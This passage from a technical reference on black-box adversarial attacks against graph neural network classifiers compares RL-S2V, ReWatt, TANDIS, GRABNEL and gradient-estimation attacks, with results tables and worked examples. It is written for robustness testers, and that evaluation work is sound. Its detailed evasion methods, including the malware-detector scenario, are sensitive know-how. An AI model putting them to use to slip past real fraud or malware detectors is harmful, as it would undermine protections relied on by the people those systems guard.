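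| Nodes per graph | Rounds | RL-S2V, practice graphs | No attack, new graphs | Random flip, new graphs | RL-S2V, new graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–20 | 2 | 42.9% | 94.7% | 78.0% | 44.0% |
| 15–20 | 5 | 91.3% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 92.0% |
| 40–50 | 2 | 61.0% | 94.7% | 75.3% | 58.7% |
| 40–50 | 5 | 49.5% | 98.7% | 87.3% | 44.7% |
| 90–100 | 2 | 66.1% | 96.7% | 69.3% | 62.7% |
| 90–100 | 5 | 64.7% | 98.0% | 80.0% | 61.3% |

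The policy did about as well on new graphs as on the ones it was trained on. The comparison with random flipping is fairer on the new graphs, because there each attack proposes one modified graph and gets no feedback. The policy's lead over random flipping ranges from 7 to 43 points. With only 150 graphs, small differences mean little. In the second row, random flips raised the accuracy by the equivalent of two graphs.

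On the practice graphs, GeneticAlg outperformed RL-S2V by 0.6 to 7 points for every graph size and victim, but it could use the victim's prediction scores, while RL-S2V had only the labels. RL-S2V did have an advantage that a black-box attacker might lack, because the victim was also a structure2vec network and so processed graphs in the same way as the policy. In two of the choices that Dai and colleagues illustrate, the policy joins nodes four steps apart. They didn't test a simple rule such as joining two distant nodes in the same component, so it isn't clear how much of the policy's success required learning.

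In the node experiments, the victim was a GCN and the attacker could delete one edge near the target. The datasets included Finance, a graph of about 2.4 million nodes built from a day's transactions at an online retailer. Exhaustive search identifies all the nodes that were vulnerable to at least one allowed deletion. The table gives the share of these nodes that each attack found, calculated for this reference from the drops in accuracy.

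| Dataset | RL-S2V, practice nodes | RL-S2V, new nodes | Random deletion, new nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 98% | 66% | 46% |
| Cora | 95% | 55% | 19% |
| PubMed | 88% | 68% | 15% |
| Finance | 94% | 93% | 38% |

The policy was much weaker on new nodes in the three citation graphs, even though these nodes came from the same graphs as the practice nodes. The Finance result is based on about 24 vulnerable nodes. The practice column is the wrong one for a tester to quote as evidence of a query-free attack.

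The node experiments allowed one deletion, and Wan and colleagues allowed one flip to match the setting of the whole-graph experiments. With a single flip, there are no earlier flips to credit and no combinations to plan, so these results test whether a policy can recognise a vulnerable pair of nodes, but not whether Q-learning can choose a good set of flips. The order of flips is a further complication, because three flips produce the same graph in any of their six possible orders. *Practicable Black-box Evasion Attacks on Link Prediction in Dynamic Graphs* (2024) attacks models that predict links in changing graphs. The order of actions also matters little there, so the attack trains its Q-function to predict only the reward. It limits the number of interactions with each target and pools experience across targets.

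### Charging for the practice

Wan and colleagues repeated the component-counting experiment and counted the queries RL-S2V made during training. They used the smallest graphs, with 15 to 20 nodes, and the victim with two rounds of message passing. Their own attack, GRABNEL, chooses flips by Bayesian optimisation. It was allowed up to 100 queries per graph, and random search up to 400. RL-S2V left the victim with about the accuracy that Dai and colleagues had reported. GRABNEL did better than both RL-S2V and random search, and used orders of magnitude fewer queries in total than RL-S2V.

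The result is sound for that test, but the test is so easy for any search that a policy that avoids searching has little to offer. A graph of 15 to 20 nodes has between 105 and 190 pairs, so an attacker with one flip could try them all using less than half of random search's allowance. Successful flips were also common. In the original experiment, a single random flip fooled this victim on about 16% of the practice graphs that it had classified correctly.

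The ranking by total queries also depends on the number of graphs attacked after training. As a hypothetical example, suppose that training takes 200,000 queries and that the policy then needs one query per graph to check its answer. If a search averages 80 queries per graph, it uses fewer queries in total for up to 2,531 graphs, and the policy uses fewer beyond that. On larger graphs, where a search might need 2,000 queries each, the policy uses fewer in total from the 101st graph.

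This assumes that the two attacks succeed equally often. Suppose the policy succeeds on only 45% of the graphs, and the attacker runs the search on the rest. If those graphs are no harder than average, the combination uses 1 + 0.55 × 80 = 45 queries per graph. It saves 35 queries per graph instead of 79, and the break-even point rises to 5,715 graphs. The graphs on which the policy fails are probably harder than average, which would raise the break-even point further.

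A tester may also have to repeat the training. Measuring how much results vary across five victim models requires five policies, unless one policy transfers between them. Changing the edge budget can also require retraining, because RL-S2V trains for a fixed number of flips. *Projective Ranking-based GNN Evasion Attacks* (2022) proposes an attack on whole-graph classifiers that learns to rank the possible changes by their expected benefit. It can reuse the ranking for other edge budgets with almost no extra computation.

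### Rewiring with a reward at every step

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring*, changed both the action and the reward. Their attack, ReWatt, chooses an existing edge and which end of it to keep, then reconnects the other end to a node two steps from the kept one. It queries the victim after every rewiring and stops when the label changes. The reward is +1 for changing the label and −1/K for each unsuccessful rewiring, where K is the number of rewirings allowed. An attack can therefore use up to K queries, but the policy gets feedback after each one.

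The victim was a three-layer GCN. Ma and colleagues set aside 8% of the graphs in two Reddit datasets and 30% of those in IMDB-M to train the policy. They gave RL-S2V two flips for each rewiring. The table shows the share of test graphs whose predicted label changed. This isn't quite the ASR, because it includes graphs whose original prediction was wrong.

| Dataset | Attack | 1 rewiring or 2 flips | 2 rewirings or 4 flips | 3 rewirings or 6 flips |
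|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDDIT-MULTI-12K | ReWatt | 14.4% | 21.6% | 23.4% |
| | RL-S2V | 9.5% | 18.5% | 21.1% |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K | ReWatt | 9.0% | 16.9% | 18.0% |
| | RL-S2V | 4.5% | 16.9% | 18.0% |
| IMDB-M | ReWatt | 23.0% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| | RL-S2V | 2.0% | 6.0% | 3.3% |

On REDDIT-MULTI-5K, the percentages fit a test set of 89 graphs, so in the first column ReWatt succeeds on eight graphs and RL-S2V on four. The difference is large only on IMDB-M. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) reports two explanations for ReWatt's advantage: a better balance of edge additions and deletions, and a reward after every step. The second can't explain much of the 21-point gap in the first column for IMDB-M, because RL-S2V's reward there comes only one flip late. RL-S2V may have been badly trained on IMDB-M. Its success rate fell when the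 budget rose from four flips to six, although a good policy could have left the extra flips unused.

With a budget of 1% of the edges, random rewiring changed the label of 1.3% of the IMDB-M graphs, compared with 23.0% for ReWatt. But random rewiring again got only one try per graph. If every graph were equally vulnerable, 20 independent tries would have been enough to match ReWatt.

Ma and colleagues also found that on REDDIT-MULTI-12K, ReWatt's successful attacks raised the average number of connected components from 2.6 to 3.02, while the same number of edge additions and deletions raised it to 5.2. They avoided molecular graphs, where rewiring may produce an invalid structure.

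### A policy that never meets the victim

*Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Sharma, Verma and colleagues, 2021) presents TANDIS, which doesn't use the victim model during training. It attacks single nodes, and its reward measures how much a flip distorts the target's neighbourhood. If the target has 10 nodes within two steps and a new edge brings in 30 more, the original nodes make up a quarter of the new neighbourhood and the distortion is 1 − 10/40 = 0.75. Finding the flips that maximize distortion is NP-hard, so no known efficient method is guaranteed to find them. TANDIS instead trains on an approximation of the distortion, computed from the node vectors of a GIN, and uses Q-learning to choose the flips.

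TANDIS doesn't require the attacker to know the victim's architecture, the labels or even the task. Training takes up to three hours per dataset and uses no victim queries. Sharma and colleagues report the relative fall in accuracy, which equals the attack success rate if the attack leaves already misclassified nodes alone. With five flips against a GCN on Cora, TANDIS reduced accuracy by 42.5%, compared with 7.6% for RL-S2V. Across five victims and two citation datasets, with budgets of one and five flips, TANDIS beat RL-S2V in 16 of 20 node-classification comparisons. One exception was a defended classifier on Citeseer, where five flips reduced accuracy by 28.6% with RL-S2V and 13.6% with TANDIS.

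It is odd that an attack with no access to the victim so often beats one designed to learn from it. RL-S2V also failed to finish within ten hours on PubMed with any budget above one flip. Together with the IMDB-M results and its losses to random rewiring in *Blackknife*, this makes RL-S2V a questionable baseline. Readers should check that the RL-S2V in a comparison beats random flips and improves as its budget grows before crediting a new attack for beating it.

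TANDIS can't attack a whole-graph classifier without modification, because it works by distorting the neighbourhood of a target node, and whole-graph classification has no target node. A version that measured distortion over the whole graph would need to be tested separately, since a large change to a graph doesn't necessarily bring it closer to another class.

### From flipping edges to adding nodes

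Gao and Xiao (2024), in *Top K Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Attacks on Heterogeneous Graph Node Classification*, attack node classifiers by changing edges in graphs that have several types of node and edge. They use a Top-K algorithm to narrow the policy's choice of actions. Much of the other recent work adds nodes instead. Zhao and Zhang, in *Highly Imperceptible Black-Box Graph Injection Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, argue that attackers often have no authority to change a graph's existing structure.

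*Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, from July 2026, makes the same argument. Its attack, TIRBA, designs a new node's features and connects the node to the target. The reward at each step is the change in the victim's loss, so the attack needs access to the victim's output scores. TIRBA had the highest misclassification rates in the paper's comparison, approaching 94% on PubMed. But the main experiments allowed only one new node with one edge, which had to go to the target. Since the policy chose only the node's features, these results measure how well it designs features and can't be compared with the success of an edge-flipping attack.

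*PEANUT* notes that G2A2C, an earlier policy that injects nodes and one of TIRBA's baselines, also needs substantial querying and training because it learns by interacting with the victim model.

### When to train a policy

A learned policy suits a tester who wants to know whether an attacker could practise on some graphs and then fool the victim on others with few or no queries. A malware author would be in that position if they had thousands of programs to disguise, the detector stayed the same for months, and submissions per program were limited. The tester should keep the practice graphs out of the test set and publish the number of training queries. A fair comparison would include a simple fixed rule, and random flips with the same number of tries as the policy on each new graph.

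A direct search is the better choice for at most a few dozen targets. It is also better when the tester runs the victim locally and wants the strongest attack on each graph, since the tester can then make many queries and the search can adapt to the target. The example rules given earlier exclude both RL-S2V and ReWatt.

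## Bayesian optimisation over edge flips

A search that attacks one target can learn only from its own queries. Bayesian optimisation uses the victim's scores from every query to update its predictions for graphs the attacker hasn't submitted yet. Random search ignores these scores, and a genetic algorithm uses them only to rank its candidates, so both can waste queries on flips that earlier scores made look unpromising. Wan and colleagues based GRABNEL on Bayesian optimisation in 2021. GRABNEL needs access to scores but no training on other graphs, so it is eligible under the example rules given earlier.

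### Predicting an answer before asking for it

Bayesian optimisation searches for the highest value of a function that can be evaluated only a limited number of times. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes the method's two parts. A surrogate predicts the function's value at any input and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. An acquisition function uses both to rate how useful it would be to evaluate each input. The method evaluates the highest-rated input, updates the surrogate with the result and repeats.

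Frazier considers Bayesian optimisation best suited to continuous inputs with fewer than 20 dimensions. Edge flipping looks like a bad match because an average PROTEINS graph has about 741 node pairs, each of which either has an edge or doesn't. Much of GRABNEL's design works around this problem.

The function GRABNEL tries to raise is the attack loss described earlier, which is negative while the victim is right and rises above zero when the attack succeeds. Its acquisition function is expected improvement. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025) defines this as the average amount by which a new evaluation is expected to improve on the best value so far. If the surrogate predicts a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the best loss so far is f, then

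EI = (μ − f)Φ(Z) + σφ(Z), with Z = (μ − f)/σ.

Φ(Z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below Z, and φ(Z) is its density at Z.

Suppose the highest loss found so far is −0.65. The surrogate predicts a loss of −0.64 for a first candidate, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and −0.90 for a second, with a standard deviation of 0.40. The first has a 69% chance of exceeding the highest loss, and the second has a 27% chance, but the first is unlikely to raise it by more than a few hundredths. The expected improvements are 0.014 and 0.065, so GRABNEL would submit the second. Probability of improvement, an older acquisition function, would choose the first. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) explains that this function considers only the chance of a gain, not its size.

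### Turning a graph into counts

The surrogate takes a list of numbers for each graph as input. GRABNEL produces this list by relabelling the nodes as in the Weisfeiler–Lehman test and counting how many nodes have each label. Wan and colleagues found that one round of relabelling worked well.

If all nodes start with the same label, one round amounts to labelling each node with its degree. The table shows the counts for the four-node path from the first section and for every graph one flip away from it. The last column gives the sum of squared degrees, which the example classifier computes.

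| Graph | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original path | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Delete 1–2 or 3–4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Delete 2–3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Add 1–4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Add 1–3 or 2–4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 18 |

GRABNEL's surrogate is a linear regression, which multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results. It can represent the example classifier's total exactly, because that total is the sum of the four counts weighted by 0, 1, 4 and 9. The attacker doesn't know these weights and must infer them from queries.

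Suppose the attacker has deleted 2–3 and, in a separate trial, added 1–4, as in the first section. The totals of 4 and 16 imply weights of 1 for degree 1 and 4 for degree 2. The attacker knows nothing yet about the other two weights, so a simplified surrogate gives both an estimate of 0 and the same uncertainty. The predicted total is then 9 for adding 1–3 and 6 for deleting 1–2. Since the two predictions are equally uncertain, expected improvement is greater for adding 1–3. The attacker makes that flip, and the attack succeeds on the third query. The true total is 18, far above the predicted 9, but the prediction was still accurate enough to identify the right flip.

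A real graph can have more patterns than the attacker has queries, so ordinary regression would overfit. GRABNEL instead uses sparse Bayesian regression, which gives each weight a normal prior centred on zero and estimates a separate variance for each one. For patterns that don't help to explain the query results, the variance shrinks and the weight stays close to zero.

The counts also let the surrogate learn from few queries. After one round of relabelling, a flip changes the labels of only its two end nodes. In a graph with no node features and degrees from 1 to 6, there are only 21 kinds of addition and 21 kinds of deletion, one for each pair of end-node degrees, however many node pairs the graph has. Flips of the same kind change the counts in the same way, so one query gives the surrogate information about all of them.

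The drawback is that flips of the same kind can have different effects on the victim. In a path on six nodes, deleting 2–3 leaves pieces of two and four nodes, while deleting 3–4 leaves two pieces of three. Both graphs have four nodes of degree 1 and two of degree 2, so the surrogate makes the same prediction for both. A victim with several rounds of message passing may score them very differently. A second round of relabelling would distinguish the two graphs, but the surrogate would have more patterns to learn.

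Counting labels doesn't work when node features are continuous, because hardly any two nodes would have the same label. In this case, GRABNEL averages each node's features with the mean of its neighbours' features and gives the surrogate the results for every node.

Wan and colleagues also compared the linear surrogate with a Gaussian process, the more usual choice in Bayesian optimisation. They trained both on 25, 50 or 100 one-flip versions of a graph and tested them on another 200, using 20 graphs from each of three datasets. The two usually predicted the loss about equally well, though the Gaussian process was arguably better on PROTEINS. The linear surrogate's uncertainty estimates were more stable. It is also much faster to fit, since its computing time grows in proportion to the number of queries, while a Gaussian process's grows with the cube of that number.

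### One flip per stage

GRABNEL doesn't search for a whole set of flips at once. It divides the query budget into as many stages as there are allowed flips, and each stage works as follows:

1. Start from a base graph, which in the first stage is the original target.
2. In the first stage, query a few random graphs that are one flip away from the base.
3. Fit the surrogate to all the answers so far.
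4. Find the one-flip graphs with the highest expected improvement and submit the best five.
5. Stop if one of them fools the victim. Otherwise return to step 3 until the stage's queries run out.
6. Make the graph with the highest loss in the stage the new base, and start the next stage.

An illustration in the published version shows losses of −0.95, −0.65 and −0.73 in one stage. The attack keeps the second graph, which has the highest loss, and the next stage gives losses of −0.42, −0.55 and −1.04. The correct class is 1.9 times as likely as the runner-up at a loss of −0.65 and 1.5 times as likely at −0.42.

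Step 4 uses a version of Dai and colleagues' genetic algorithm. Half of the first population of 100 are random flips, and the rest are variations on the three best queries that keep one node of the flipped pair and change the other. The algorithm then runs ten rounds of evolution, with at most 500 evaluations, all on the surrogate. Submitting five graphs at a time can waste queries, because mirror-image flips such as 1–3 and 2–4 get the same rating and may end up in the same batch.

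Splitting the attack into stages makes the search much smaller. An average PROTEINS graph has 741 possible flips, which give about 67.5 million possible sets of three. Three stages of one flip each involve at most 2,223 candidates. The stages also suit a linear surrogate, which can't represent interactions between patterns, because it only has to predict the effect of one flip on the current base graph and can adjust after each stage.

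In exchange, the attack can miss combinations whose individual flips look bad on their own. Suppose the four-node classifier predicts B only when the total is exactly 12, and the attack loss is 1 − |total − 12|. The original path has a total of 10 and a loss of −1. Deleting 1–2 and adding 1–3 makes a star with a total of 12, so an attack with two flips should succeed. Of the 15 possible pairs of flips, 4 succeed.

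A staged search never finds them. The best first flip adds 1–4, which makes a cycle with a total of 16 and a loss of −3. The best second flip then deletes any edge of the cycle, which produces another path with a loss of −1. More stages wouldn't help, because the search would keep closing and reopening the cycle. A staged search that rejected worse graphs would also fail, because every single flip from the path produces a worse graph. Two random flips succeed 27% of the time.

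Akhondzadeh and colleagues argue that greedy choices can find the best attack with up to two flips and that the problem gets much harder above three. In the example, however, greedy choices miss the best two-flip attack. GRABNEL is partly protected against bad early choices because a later stage can flip a pair back, though this uses up a stage. Wan and colleagues saw it happen occasionally.

### Results on four datasets

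Wan and colleagues tested GRABNEL on four graph classification datasets from the TU collection: IMDB-M, PROTEINS, COLLAB and REDDIT-MULTI-5K. They attacked a three-layer GCN, a five-layer GIN and Graph U-Net. They allowed 40 queries per permitted flip, up to 20,000 per graph. With an edge budget of 0.03n², the cap takes effect above 129 nodes. For a 300-node graph, the budget permits 2,700 flips, but the cap allows only about 7 queries per flip.

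Random search lowered the GCN's accuracy on PROTEINS from 71.7% to 19.5%, the genetic algorithm lowered it to 14.9%, and GRABNEL lowered it to 10.8%. On COLLAB, the three attacks lowered accuracy from 79.7% to 67.0%, 58.6% and 35.4%, respectively. The table gives the ASRs, calculated for this reference from the published accuracies. The gradient attack had full access to the victim's weights, and Wan and colleagues didn't report results for it in every setting.

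| Victim | Dataset | Random | Genetic | GRABNEL | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | IMDB-M | 6.1% | 5.4% | 10.5% | 22.2% |
| GCN | PROTEINS | 72.9% | 79.3% | 84.9% | 29.5% |
| GCN | COLLAB | 16.0% | 26.5% | 55.6% | 54.0% |
| GCN | REDDIT-MULTI-5K | 27.5% | 37.5% | 47.5% | – |
| GIN | IMDB-M | 17.2% | 18.8% | 21.8% | 23.1% |
| GIN | PROTEINS | 67.1% | 78.1% | 84.8% | 83.1% |
| GIN | COLLAB | 9.6% | 10.5% | 29.0% | 33.2% |
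| GIN | REDDIT-MULTI-5K | 11.6% | 12.5% | 39.5% | – |
| Graph U-Net | IMDB-M | 18.1% | 20.5% | 25.3% | – |
| Graph U-Net | PROTEINS | 5.6% | 5.6% | 26.0% | – |

GRABNEL beat both other black-box attacks in every row. Its lead over the genetic algorithm is small where random search already does well and largest on COLLAB and REDDIT-MULTI-5K, whose graphs are bigger.

GRABNEL also misses vulnerable graphs. Against the GCN on IMDB-M, which has the smallest graphs in the study, the gradient attack succeeded more than twice as often as GRABNEL did, so at least 12% of the targets had a successful set of flips that GRABNEL didn't find.

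Some of the gaps between attacks are too small to interpret. The Graph U-Net accuracies on IMDB-M are consistent with a test set of 150 graphs, of which the victim model classified 83 correctly before the attack. GRABNEL succeeded on 21 of these 83 and the genetic algorithm on 17. The difference is clearer on PROTEINS, where GRABNEL succeeded on about 23 of 89 graphs and each of the other attacks on 5, but that comparison covers only one dataset and apparently one trained victim.

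GRABNEL can also do worse than random search and the genetic algorithm when very few queries are allowed. Those two methods use the whole edge budget from the first query, so their attack success rates rise faster at first. GRABNEL spends its first 40 queries on single flips, so an attacker limited to 40 queries would never test two flips together. A tester with a fixed query budget should therefore divide it by the number of allowed flips before starting, so that 100 queries and 4 flips would give each stage 25 queries.

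### What is left without the surrogate

GRABNEL differs from random search in both its stages and its surrogate, so the table above can't show which one matters. Wan and colleagues separated their effects with SequentialRandom, the random search described earlier that commits to one change at a time. It has GRABNEL's stages but no surrogate. The next table gives the ASRs, again calculated for this reference, with an edge budget of 0.03n².

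| Victim | Dataset | Random | SequentialRandom | GRABNEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | IMDB-M | 6.1% | 8.5% | 10.5% |
| GCN | PROTEINS | 72.9% | 85.9% | 84.9% |
| GCN | COLLAB | 16.0% | 37.5% | 55.6% |
| Graph U-Net | IMDB-M | 18.1% | 24.0% | 25.3% |
| Graph U-Net | PROTEINS | 5.6% | 16.2% | 26.0% |

Against the GCN on PROTEINS, the surrogate did not improve the final result, as SequentialRandom lowered accuracy to 10.1% and GRABNEL lowered it to 10.8%. In every row, at least half of GRABNEL's advantage over random search remains without the surrogate. SequentialRandom takes a few lines of code and has no model to tune, so a new attack with score access should have to beat it. Plain random search is too weak a baseline because it does not use the scores.

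A variant that kept the surrogate but proposed all its flips at once instead of in stages did much better than random search on PROTEINS and the handwritten-digit graphs, but worse than the full attack on both. Wan and colleagues think the space of complete flip sets was too large for the surrogate to learn.

The tie on PROTEINS is largely due to the loose edge budget. By this reference's calculation, if SequentialRandom draws 40 different pairs out of 741, it has only a 5% chance of including the best flip, but the best flip it draws will rank about 18th on average. An attacker with 46 stages can succeed with the 18th-best flip each time, because the effects add up and later flips can make up for any shortfall. A surrogate that finds better flips is more useful to an attacker with only two stages, who can't rely on later flips in this way.

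The success rates given earlier for smaller edge budgets fit this explanation, although the query budget was also smaller. SequentialRandom reduced the GCN's accuracy to 32.1% at 0.003n² and 60.5% at 0.001n², while GRABNEL reduced it to 26.4% and 52.6%.

Graph size probably matters for the same reason. Sampling 40 different node pairs at random covers half of the 78 pairs in an average IMDB-M graph, where the surrogate can improve little on random sampling, but only 1.5% of the pairs in an average COLLAB graph.

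The surrogate probably helps, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that GRABNEL beats plain random search. GRABNEL is ahead of SequentialRandom in all these comparisons except at the largest budget on PROTEINS, and it usually needed fewer queries on the individual targets that Wan and colleagues plotted. However, they give no standard deviations for the two smaller budgets. The Graph U-Net accuracies on PROTEINS suggest a test set of 112 graphs. If the GCN figures come from one victim and a test set of that size, GRABNEL's lead is about six graphs at 0.003n² and about nine at 0.001n². A lead of six would pass the paired test described earlier only if SequentialRandom never succeeded where GRABNEL failed. On COLLAB the gap is 14 points of accuracy, but the standard deviations over three trials are 7 and 9 points.

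### Where the flips fall

GRABNEL's flips tended to cluster, with many sharing an end node or lying a short distance apart. This would explain why the two-hop and rewiring rules weakened the attack so little on PROTEINS. The two-hop rule may even help the search by removing candidates. In a 39-node graph where every node has four neighbours, it allows at most 312 of the 741 pairs.

Some of the clustering may come from the attack. GRABNEL builds half of its candidates by keeping one end of a successful flip and moving the other, so its search favours flips next to earlier ones. SequentialRandom draws node pairs from the whole graph, so checking whether its flips also cluster would show how much of the clustering is due to the victim model.

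The flips also changed the graphs' communities, which are groups of nodes with many edges within the group and few to other nodes. On IMDB-M, attacks on the GCN tended to break communities up by deleting edges within them, or merge them by adding edges between them. Attacks on the GIN instead added edges within communities and deleted edges between them. A fixed attack rule based on these patterns would therefore have to differ for each victim model.

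In the Twitter experiment, GRABNEL almost never attached its new accounts to the original tweet. It chose accounts at the edge of the discussion, which had few connections. When the victim model counted connected components, many of the successful flips added edges that formed rings, which were rare in the random training graphs. Wan and colleagues found these patterns by looking at examples and give no counts, so the patterns are better treated as ideas for new attacks than as measured weaknesses.

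### When the surrogate is worth its time

GRABNEL uses fewer queries by doing more computation between them. On a desktop computer, fitting the surrogate and choosing the next queries took about 0.5 seconds for a 17-node graph and 0.7 seconds for a 72-node graph. It took 3.3 seconds for a 1,961-node graph, even with the relabelling rounds turned off. On the small graphs, most of this time was spent converting lists of flips into graph objects, which a better implementation could do in parallel. A whole attack usually took less than a minute on IMDB-M and about an hour on COLLAB.

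An hour is a long time if the tester runs the victim locally. An average COLLAB graph has about 2,738 node pairs and a budget of 167 flips, so trying every pair in every stage would take about 457,000 queries. A victim that classifies 1,000 graphs per second would process them in less than eight minutes. This exhaustive search would always find the best flip of each stage, whereas the surrogate can only estimate it. GRABNEL makes sense when queries are slow, expensive or limited by the rules of the test.

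### Later work

GRABNEL has no obvious successor among query-based attacks that flip edges to fool whole-graph classifiers. In *Bayesian Optimisation of Functions on Graphs*, Wan, Osselin and colleagues (2023) turned to a different problem, searching one large graph for the node with the highest value.

*Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (Liu, Huang and Zuo, 2025) presents a related attack that adds nodes to fool a node classifier. The attack gives each new node a copy of the target's features, then searches for a small set of features to change. It uses query results to update a probability for each feature, and these probabilities guide the next choice. Like GRABNEL, it uses Bayesian updating, but it has no model that predicts the loss of an untried graph.

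*A Novel Unsupervised Structural Attack and Defense for Graph Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on whole-graph classifiers that uses one to three flips and no queries. The attack trains its own GNN on unlabelled graphs, then trains a second network to predict how far each flip would move the graph's vector. It scores every pair of nodes on the original graph and flips the highest-ranked pairs together, whereas GRABNEL re-examines the graph after each flip. With three flips, it lowered a GCN's accuracy by up to 6.67 points. The paper describes GRABNEL but leaves it out of the experiments, although GRABNEL's surrogate should help most when the attacker has only one to three flips. Including it would have shown more directly how much an attacker gains from 40 to 120 queries.

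Wan and colleagues also left tests on defended classifiers to future work. A tester can run them with their released code, which covers the GCN, GIN and Graph U-Net victim models, random search, the genetic algorithm and the gradient attack. The code's description doesn't list SequentialRandom, so the tester may have to write that baseline separately.

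## Estimating gradients from returned scores

GRABNEL uses the victim's scores to predict which flip will help most. An attacker can also use them to estimate the gradient, which a black-box attacker can't compute directly without the victim's weights. If adding an edge with a small weight lowers the margin, the gradient for that node pair is negative. Attacks on image classifiers have used this method since at least 2017. It is less suited to graphs, because a real edge is either present or absent and 50 queries are very few for thousands of node pairs.

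### Fractional flips and rounding

Gradient methods need quantities that can change gradually, so the attacker first relaxes the problem by giving every node pair a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the pair stays as it is, at 1 it is flipped, and at 0.3 the attack adds 30% of a missing edge or removes 30% of an existing one. The edge budget becomes a limit on the sum of these numbers. PR-BCD, described earlier, also uses fractional flips, but with exact gradients.

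The attacker must eventually round each node pair's value back to 0 or 1. Suppose three pairs have the values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the budget is two flips. Random rounding flips each pair with a probability equal to its value. This gives two flips on average, but 27% of the time it flips all three pairs and exceeds the budget. Top-B rounding flips the B pairs with the highest values, here the first two. It always stays within the budget, but it uses only the ranking of the values, so it would flip the same two pairs if the third value were 0.

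Wang and colleagues point out that random rounding preserves each pair's value on average, but it does not preserve the victim's output. In the four-node path, half of the edge 1–3 gives a total of 13.5, while rounding gives either 10 or 18, which average 14. The gap is small here, but in the earlier example with two partial edges it determined whether the attack succeeded.

### One pair at a time

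The most direct way to estimate a gradient is to change one input value slightly and measure the effect. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) does this for images. For each pixel value, the attack queries the victim once with the value raised by a small step h and once with it lowered by h, then divides the difference between the two results by 2h. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, or optimisation from function values alone.

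Estimating the slope along one coordinate takes two queries. An image for the Inception-v3 classifier has 268,203 values, so a full gradient would take 536,406 queries. Chen and colleagues considered that impractical, so their attack, ZOO, uses coordinate descent, which estimates the slope for a small batch of pixels, updates them, and then moves to another batch. ZOO was about as effective as a leading white-box attack.

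The comparison by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, assumes that ZOO estimates the full gradient. The coordinate version could use their 50 queries to measure 25 node pairs, less than 1% of those at a Cora node, and still act on the results.

Many victims also can't accept a fraction of an edge. For example, a malware detector that builds the call graph itself can't receive 1% of a function call. The smallest step is then a whole flip, and the finite difference is the change that the flip causes. For the edge 1–3 in the four-node path, this step gives the true rise of 8, whereas the exact gradient gave 6.

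Coordinate descent with whole flips tries a sample of single flips, keeps the best one and repeats. This is the same attack as SequentialRandom, which appeared earlier, so the simplest adaptation of ZOO to unweighted graphs is a strong baseline and needs no gradient theory.

### One query for all pairs at once

Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2005), in *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting*, showed how to get an estimate for every coordinate from one query. The attacker draws a random direction u, a list of d numbers scaled to length 1, and evaluates the function f a small distance δ away along it. The estimate is

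(d/δ) × f(x + δu) × u.

The estimate weights each direction by the value of f at distance δ in that direction. Its average over all directions equals the gradient of a smoothed version of f, whose value at each point is the average of f over a ball of radius δ around that point. This holds even if f is not differentiable.

The estimates are right on average, but individual ones can be far off. Suppose half of the edge 1–3 has already been added to the four-node path, and only that edge can vary. The margin is 3.5 and its true slope is −8. With one coordinate, u can only be +1 or −1.

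| Step δ | Estimate if u = +1 | Estimate if u = −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26.8 | −42.8 | −8 |
| 0.01 | 342 | −358 | −8 |

Half the estimates have the wrong sign, and a smaller step makes them worse. This happens because the whole margin is divided by δ, although only its change is informative. Subtracting 3.5 from each value before dividing would give −8.2 and −7.8 in the first row.

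A two-point estimate makes a second query and subtracts the value it returns. According to *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025), the variance of one-point estimates can grow with d² and grows without bound as the step shrinks, while the variance of two-point estimates often grows only in proportion to d. Flaxman and colleagues suggested subtracting the value from the previous round instead, which avoids the second query. *Can a One-Point Feedback Zeroth-order Algorithm Achieve Linear Dimension Dependent Sample Complexity?* (2025) describes later algorithms that do this and need fewer samples as a result.

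Flaxman and colleagues estimated the gradient from one point because the function in their problem changes every round, so nobody can evaluate the same function twice. For example, a company might set an advertising budget each week and see only that week's profit. A trained victim model has fixed weights, so an attacker can query it at two nearby points and seems to have little reason to accept the extra noise of a one-point estimate.

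### The bandit attack, line by line

Wang and colleagues built their 2022 attack on the one-point estimate. "Bandit" is the name for problems where the player sees only the payoff of the option they chose, as with a slot machine. For a target node in a graph of N nodes, the attack keeps a list v of N numbers, one for each node the target could be joined to or cut from, all starting at 0. Each round has five steps:

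1. Draw a random direction u of length 1.
2. Compute v + δu.
3. Round it by setting the B highest entries to 1 and the rest to 0.
4. Submit the graph with those B flips and compute the loss L, which is the margin, cut off at a floor of −κ.
5. Subtract η(N/δ)Lu from v, then project the result onto a shrunken version of the budget.

Here η is the step size, and projection moves a point to the nearest one that satisfies the constraints. Each entry must lie between 0 and 1 − α, the entries must sum to at most (1 − α)B, and the total cost has a similar limit. After T rounds, the attack returns the last set of flips.

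For whole graphs, Wang and colleagues flatten the matrix of possible flips into a list and run the same steps. A tester who reimplements this should list each node pair once, because the full matrix has two entries for every pair and the top B entries could include one without the other.

The rounding in step 3 ensures that the victim receives only ordinary graphs, but it breaks the gradient estimate when it produces the same flips for every u. The one-point formula works because the loss at x + δu depends on u. Without that dependence, the estimate averages to zero.

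### What the stated settings do

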